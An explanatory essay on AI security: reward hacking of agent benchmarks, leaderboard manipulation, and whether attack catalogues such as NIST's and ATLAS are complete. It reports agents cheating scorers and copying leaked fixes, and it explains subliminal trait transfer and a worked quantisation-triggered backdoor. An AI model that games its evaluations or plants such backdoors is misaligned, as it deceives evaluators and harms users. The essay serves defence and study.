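An agent that can run commands may be able to reach the software that scores it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents under evaluation had attacked an outside company's systems, apparently more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers.

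Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended work. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the official fixes in the project's history, which the test had left accessible.

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to find such weaknesses before a model does. In this system, a coding agent inspects a benchmark and writes a program to cheat it, using only information and actions available to a model in a normal run. The programs reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws in total, many of which involved misplaced trust, such as letting the agent and the scorer share an environment or accepting test results that the agent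 could have altered. The experiment measured how easily someone could cheat these benchmarks, not how often models cheat in ordinary evaluations.

### Why accidents matter for security too

An answer key can be wrong, or a crawler can collect a test, without any adversary, but rigging a vote requires one. Publishing only the best of 27 results falls between these cases because the leaderboard's operators allowed it. Reward hacking doesn't require a hostile person, but testers still have to plan for it as they would for an attack, because a capable agent may search for weaknesses and try another approach when one fails.

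Accidental errors in evaluation can lead to bad security decisions, whether they make scores too low or too high. OpenAI says that tracking coding ability is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks. If faulty tests reject correct solutions, a model looks less capable than it is, and its developer may release it with too few safeguards. If questions from a safety test leak into training, a model may look safer than it is.

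Attackers can also manipulate leaderboards more directly, to spread malicious models. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) considers an attacker who trains a model both to misbehave and to score well enough to reach a chosen rank. A company that picks its model from the top of the list then installs the attacker's model.

Accidental flaws and attacks also need different remedies. Correcting an answer key fixes that error permanently, but an attacker who loses one method will look for another. Attackers can also exploit accidental flaws by deliberately submitting wrong answers that a faulty test accepts.

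### Protections and their gaps

Developers can keep a private held-out set that crawlers cannot collect, but somebody still has to hold the questions. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Testing a model through its provider's servers also sends the questions to that provider. Outsiders cannot correct errors in questions they cannot see.

A canary string is a unique marker that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a finished model can recite the string, it was probably trained on those files. But the method depends on developers filtering their data, and it misses copies that leave out the string. It would not have fully protected SWE-bench Verified, because the repairs were already public in the original projects.

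Fresh questions help because a model cannot have memorised something written after its training ended. Chatbot Arena gets new prompts from its users every day, but they resemble the old ones. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test made from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data. New questions also need checking, and scores from different months' sets may not be comparable.

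Access control keeps the system under test away from the answers and the scorer. The scorer can run on a separate machine and treat everything the system produces as untrusted. Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to attack four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws, repaired what it found, and repeated the process. The share of tasks on which it could cheat fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, and to zero for two of the benchmarks within three rounds. These results cover only the attacks that BenchJack could find, and a better attacker may find more.

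Voting sites can control access with logins, vote limits and tests that block automated programs. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* concludes that these measures raise the cost of an attack but cannot stop someone who hires enough people. Statistical checks have similar limits. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted past results, but their attack still gained six or seven places. A check for unusual voters caught one version of the attack, but when about 20% of the attack's votes imitated normal users, detection fell to 20% and the attack kept more than 85% of its effect.

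Audits can catch problems that the other measures miss. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated audit of a benchmark that people had already reviewed. The audit found 12 defects, all of which the benchmark's makers later confirmed. Auditing 50 complex tasks with five models cost less than $15, but experts still had to check the findings. Testers can also audit what an agent did during a test. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, language models read every run, and people checked each suspected attempt to cheat against the commands the agent had issued. The reviewers did not rely on the agent's stated reasoning, because models differ greatly in how much of it they reveal. This kind of review depends on an accurate log of the agent's commands, so testers have to store the log where the agent cannot change it.

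## Why the list of known attacks is probably incomplete

BenchJack can only repair the flaws it finds, and every team that tests a system against known attacks has the same problem. The problem grows with the number of attacks missing from the team's list.

### What the claim covers

People describe attacks at several levels of detail, and the claim that the list is incomplete is not equally plausible at all of them.

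| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Break the integrity of an assistant's answers |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection |
| Abuse case | A supplier's email makes the assistant leave a rival's offer out of its summary |
| Input | The exact wording of that email |

An abuse case describes a way someone could deliberately make a system do harm. It combines a technique with a particular system and victim.

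The list of attackers' goals may be complete by construction. If an owner writes down who may see which information, what the system should output and when it must be available, any attack that matters to the owner violates at least one of these requirements. NIST's taxonomy has a fourth violation for generative systems, misuse, but an owner could count a forbidden answer as a loss of integrity. The extra category makes such attacks easier to find in the index but doesn't fill a logical gap.

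A list of attack inputs can never be complete. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. But a defender does not need to list every such prompt if they all use the same few techniques.

We should therefore test whether techniques and abuse cases are missing. Some may be missing from one catalogue although researchers know about them, and others may be unknown to every defender. For example, NIST's index has no class for attacks on evaluation data, although researchers have published several, such as vote rigging. Reading more papers can close that gap, but it can't uncover attacks that no defender knows about.

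### What changed between dated catalogues

The 2019 guide by Marshall and colleagues lists eleven kinds of threat, including data poisoning, adversarial inputs, model theft and backdoored models. It does not list prompt injection, in which, for example, a stranger's email contains instructions to someone else's AI assistant. The nearest entry is neural net reprogramming, in which specially made inputs get a model to do a task its developer did not intend.

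The January 2024 and March 2025 editions of NIST's attack taxonomy have nearly the same headings in their sections on classifiers and other predictive systems. Both list four kinds of poisoning and four kinds of privacy attack. The 2024 edition already had headings for direct and indirect prompt injection, and the 2025 edition adds one for the security of agents. The 2025 index numbers 23 attacks separately, but three of them are called model poisoning. NIST found an error in that index in June 2025.

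Neither edition claims to be exhaustive. The field has produced more than 11,000 papers since 2021, and the 2025 edition aims to cover the most widely studied and currently effective attacks. This is a sensible way to choose, but it leaves out attacks that few people have studied.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a larger catalogue called ATLAS. It grew out of a 2020 project by MITRE, Microsoft and 11 other organisations, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic (the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack), then by technique and sub-technique. The table combines totals from MITRE (2021), MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

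| ATLAS release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 |

The number of tactics has hardly changed, while techniques and sub-techniques together have almost tripled, from 47 to 140. ATLAS has continued to grow since. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that one project begun in 2024 contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases.

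These totals say little about how many of the new entries are new mechanisms. The September 2025 release added 15 entries, eight of which are sub-techniques. Most of the seven full techniques have a close counterpart in ordinary hacking:

| New technique | Older counterpart |
|---|---|
| Discovering an agent's configuration | Surveying a network before an attack |
| Modifying an agent's configuration | Changing a program's settings to keep access |
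| Taking credentials from an agent's configuration | Reading passwords from a settings file |
| Harvesting credentials through retrieval | Searching shared folders for passwords |
| Taking data from AI services | Copying a company's stored files |
| Sending data out through an agent's tools | Sending stolen data through an approved web service |
| Poisoning an agent's context | Planting false records, though here the text can also act as instructions |

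Only context poisoning comes close to a new mechanism, and it is a longer-lasting form of prompt injection. The same release renamed an existing technique from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so anyone counting new names would wrongly count it as a new attack.

The 2019 list missed at least one important mechanism, prompt injection, which got its name three years later. Since then, catalogues have mostly gained finer labels and applications to new products. The gaps in earlier lists are a reason to expect gaps in the current ones, but they don't show that many mechanisms are missing.

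### A trait that passes through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025), published a few months after NIST's 2025 edition, is better evidence that attack lists are missing mechanisms. It showed that a language model can pass a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

Researchers instructed a small commercial model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls. This model, the teacher, then continued lists of random numbers. The researchers discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format, so the remaining data never mentioned animals. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

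Harmful traits also passed through numbers. One teacher model had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code, and students trained on its numbers gave some malicious answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

A model with two parameters shows how this can happen. Suppose the same parameters, a and b, determine what the model writes about numbers and what it thinks of owls:

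number output = 2a + b

owl score = a

Teacher and student both start with a = 0 and b = 0, where a is the owl score and 2a + b is the number output. Someone gives the teacher its preference for owls by raising its a to 1, which also raises its number output from 0 to 2. The student then learns to copy that number output. Gradient descent changes a twice as much as b, because the output depends on a twice as strongly, and stops at a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, where the student's output is also 2. The student's owl score is now 0.8, although it trained only on numbers.

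The effect depends on the two models sharing their internal arrangement. If the student's owl score were a − 2b, the same training would leave it at 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0. Cloud and colleagues found that in real models, too, traits generally did not pass between models with different starting parameters. Traits did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same parameters. The researchers also proved that if a student starts from the teacher's original parameters, one small enough step of imitation cannot move it away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on.

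They tested the same idea on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, adding a few extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on digits as usual, then trained the student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified more than half of the real digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

An attacker could use this by publishing a harmless-looking dataset written by a corrupted model. Neither a filter for harmful content nor a human reviewer would find anything. But the attacker would have to use the same base model as the victim, which is possible when the victim builds on a popular open model and much harder when the model is private. The students also trained only on the teacher's output, so the experiments don't show that a few such examples in a large dataset would be enough.

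The channel Cloud and colleagues described is the clearest case of a mechanism that was available to attackers before it was on any public list. Developers had been training models on other models' output for years before anyone described it. It could now be classed as clean-label poisoning, since each example looks correct, but a reviewer working through the older catalogues would have had no reason to check for it. Nobody has reported criminals using the method.

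### Models that turn harmful when compressed

Developers often compress a finished model so that it runs on phones or cheaper computers. This process, called quantisation, stores each parameter less precisely, typically as an 8-bit or 4-bit whole number instead of a 32-bit decimal. Vassilev and colleagues report recent research in which common quantisation methods turned a seemingly harmless language model into a harmful one.

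An attacker can publish a model that behaves well until a customer compresses it, because many different values round to the same number. Suppose a model misbehaves when three of its weights add up to more than 1, and compression rounds every weight to the nearest 0.5. The attacker first makes a harmful model in which all three weights are 0.5, then lowers each to 0.26. The total falls from 1.5 to 0.78, so the published model behaves well. When a customer compresses it, each weight rounds back to 0.5, the total returns to 1.5, and the model misbehaves.

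A conventional backdoor needs a trigger in the input, but here the customer sets off the harmful behaviour by compressing the model, so the attacker never has to send anything. Tests on the published model can miss this behaviour, however thorough they are, because the model behaves well until it is compressed.

Vassilev and colleagues discuss the method but don't list it in their index, where it would fit under model poisoning. Whether it counts as a missing technique therefore depends partly on how finely one divides the list. That question matters less to a customer than checking the compressed model as well as the original.

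### New uses for old techniques

New kinds of product create new abuse cases even when no new attack technique appears. If there were 100 techniques and 20 kinds of product, there would be 2,000 pairs, and each new kind of product would add another 100. Most pairs make no sense, but somebody has to examine them to find the ones that do.

The guide by Marshall and colleagues gives some examples that a reader would not infer from a list of techniques. In one, trolls use a certain word abusively until a moderation system learns to ban it, which locks out legitimate users whose names contain that word. In another, an attacker submits antivirus software to a malware database as malware, hoping that other products will learn to block it. Both are data poisoning, but in each case the victim loses a service that the attacker did not attack directly.

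Vision-language models have also created new uses for adversarial inputs. Researchers have been making models misread pictures for more than a decade, but an altered watch photograph like the one in Zhang and colleagues' tests became useful to a dishonest seller only once people began asking assistants what to buy. The people best placed to foresee such uses often work in sales, medicine or moderation and may never read a list of attacks.

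Companies keep inventing products, so the list of abuse cases is almost certainly incomplete, but the missing cases are not necessarily hard to find. A team that knows its own product can work out many of them from old techniques, and Marshall and colleagues suggest starting with news of attacks on similar products.

### Attacks that nobody reports

A company with a poisoned model may see only a few odd answers and blame them on ordinary error, whereas a company whose files have been encrypted by ransomware knows at once that something is wrong. Marshall and colleagues ask teams how they would notice wrong outputs that cause no error reports, and whether outside data suppliers would be able to warn their customers of a break-in.

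Even a victim who finds out may not publish the details, because publication can damage its reputation and help other attackers. With invented numbers, suppose 1,000 companies suffer a poisoning attack. One in ten notices the bad outputs, a quarter of those trace them to hostile data, and a fifth of those publish what they learned:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 5 reports

Five reports are still enough to put the technique on a list. Missing incidents therefore do not automatically mean missing techniques. But each attack in this example has only a 0.5% chance of becoming public, so a technique that attackers have used 20 times would probably remain unknown:

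chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^20 ≈ 9.5%

Poor reporting thus hides new and rare techniques more than common ones. ATLAS partly makes up for this by including attacks known only from research. Since September 2025, MITRE has marked each technique as feasible (shown in research), demonstrated (shown on a realistic system) or realized (used in a real incident). Researchers have also looked for unreported attacks, and Carlini and colleagues found none in their search of expired domains. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare, but it is not evidence that they are common.

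### Estimating how many are missing

The method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake can also be used to estimate how many attack types nobody has listed. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Two teams search independently for ways to attack the same system. Team A finds 20 types, team B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Together they know of

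20 + 15 − 10 = 25 types

Team B found 10 of team A's 20, or half. If it found half of all the types that exist, its 15 must be half of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

So about five types remain unknown to both teams. The estimate depends heavily on the overlap:

| Types on both lists | Known types | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27 | 37.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
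| 12 | 23 | 25 | 2 |

Chance alone could easily change the overlap by one or two. The teams also have to agree on what counts as one type of attack. If they give the same type different names, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

A more serious problem is that teams of security researchers are rarely independent. Suppose 100 types of attack exist, but only 30 appear in well-known papers, and both teams look only for those 30. Team A finds 20 and team B finds 15. By chance, about 10 will be on both lists, so the formula gives 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. This is the number of types in the well-known papers, and it leaves out the other 70. In less extreme cases the estimate is still too low, but by a smaller amount, because the types that are easy for one team to find are usually easy for the other.

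The published catalogues share their origins in this way. Microsoft took part in the project that became ATLAS, and MITRE drew 14 of the 16 tactics in the 2021 release, along with several techniques, from its older catalogue of ordinary attacks. The formula would therefore probably underestimate the total if applied to these catalogues.

A better test would use teams with different training and keep them from seeing each other's lists or the standard catalogues. Even then, the method cannot count attack types that no team could find. It also assumes that the total stays the same during the search, but new products keep adding abuse cases.

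Using a language model as a second team does not solve this. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) used a language model to propose about 1,700 threats to systems of cooperating agents. They organised these into 193 items and checked whether each of 16 security frameworks covered them. The best framework covered 65.3% by their scoring, and five items appeared in none of the frameworks.

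The 16 frameworks together may miss more than the 2.6% of threats (5/193) found in the comparison. A language model learns from published text, so it tends to propose what people have already described. Some of its threats may also not work in practice, because a single expert did the initial review. The comparison still suggests that relying on one framework leaves larger gaps than using several.

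### Objections

Catalogues of attacks on ordinary software grow too. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of what intruders do on computer networks. ATT&CK's main section had 196 techniques and 411 sub-techniques in version 13, from 2023, according to Industrial Cyber's *ATT&CK v13 released, now offers ICS asset refactoring, analytics pseudocode*. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, a total increase of about 16% in three and a half years.

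ATLAS has grown much faster, but this is weak evidence that attacks on AI are harder to list. A young catalogue has a backlog to work through, and its growth also depends on how many people contribute. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies for their help with the recent additions. The objection is right that incompleteness is not unique to machine learning, but it gives no reason to think that either catalogue is complete.

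Sceptics can also point out that many additions are variants or new labels, as they are in ATT&CK. MITRE split one ATT&CK tactic, Defense Evasion, into two, which added a category without adding an attack (*Updates*, April 2026). *AutoSUT* (2026) counts 835 technique entries in the main section of ATT&CK version 18.1, which MITRE's *Version History* dates to October 2025. MITRE had withdrawn or replaced 144 of them, leaving 691 active. Withdrawn entries occasionally return, as one for mobile phones did in October 2026 after being absent since version 11.

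This objection is a strong reason not to measure danger by the total number of listed attacks. But a variant can matter if it gets past a defence that stops the original. Image classifiers trained to resist one kind of change to an image have failed against others, and a filter that blocks an injected instruction in English may miss it in another language. Defenders have to treat such variants as separate attacks, even if a catalogue editor can reasonably list them as one technique.

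The strongest practical objection is that real intruders mostly use ordinary means, such as stolen passwords and badly configured servers. In the Cline case, for example, somebody misused a publishing credential. Most companies should therefore fix their ordinary security first. But ordinary break-ins are easier to notice than poisoned models, so published incidents probably exaggerate their share. The objection also concerns only how much the missing techniques matter today, not whether they exist.

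The list of abuse cases is almost certainly incomplete, and the list of techniques very probably is too. The evidence does not show how many techniques are missing or how dangerous they are. Subliminal learning and models that turn harmful after compression are good evidence that defenders can overlook whole attack channels. But both examples come from laboratories, and two are too few to estimate how often new channels are discovered.

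### Which defences need a complete list

Defences that recognise attacks one by one suffer most from an incomplete list. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) describes this limit in tools that match computer activity to ATT&CK techniques. These tools depend on prewritten rules, which in practice cover only a fraction of the listed techniques, and they cannot identify a technique that nobody has modelled. Filters for injected phrases have the same weakness.

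Other defences need a different kind of list:

| Defence | What defenders must specify in advance | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rules and phrase filters | Known attacks | Attacks for which nobody has written a rule |
| Adversarial training | Kinds of change to the input | Other kinds of change |
| Backdoor scanners | The form a backdoor is likely to take | Backdoors of another form |
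| Certified defences | A limit on what the attacker can change | Attacks beyond that limit |
| Hashes | The correct version of each file | Files that were hostile from the start |
| Restricted permissions | What the system may read and do | Harm through permitted actions or overlooked connections |

Certified defences, hashes and permissions can protect against attacks that nobody has anticipated. If an agent has no way to send money, no injection can make it send money. Defenders still have to identify all of their system's connections, and the designers of the Cline job overlooked the cache that it shared with the publishing system. But a system's owner can inspect its connections, unlike attacks that have yet to be invented.

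Testing against known attacks is still worthwhile because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, it can block many routes of attack and make an attack take more resources than some attackers have. They want researchers to judge a new defence by how well it handles unforeseen attacks. For high-stakes uses, they suggest that organisations may need measures beyond such testing.

Some of these measures take little effort. A team that tests the exact file it will run, after compression and every other change, would have a chance of catching a model that turns harmful when compressed, even if the team had never heard of the method. Defending against subliminal learning requires records of which model generated the data, because the attack can't be detected from the data's content. With those records, a developer can refuse data from an untrusted model, particularly one that shares a base model with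 the developer's own.
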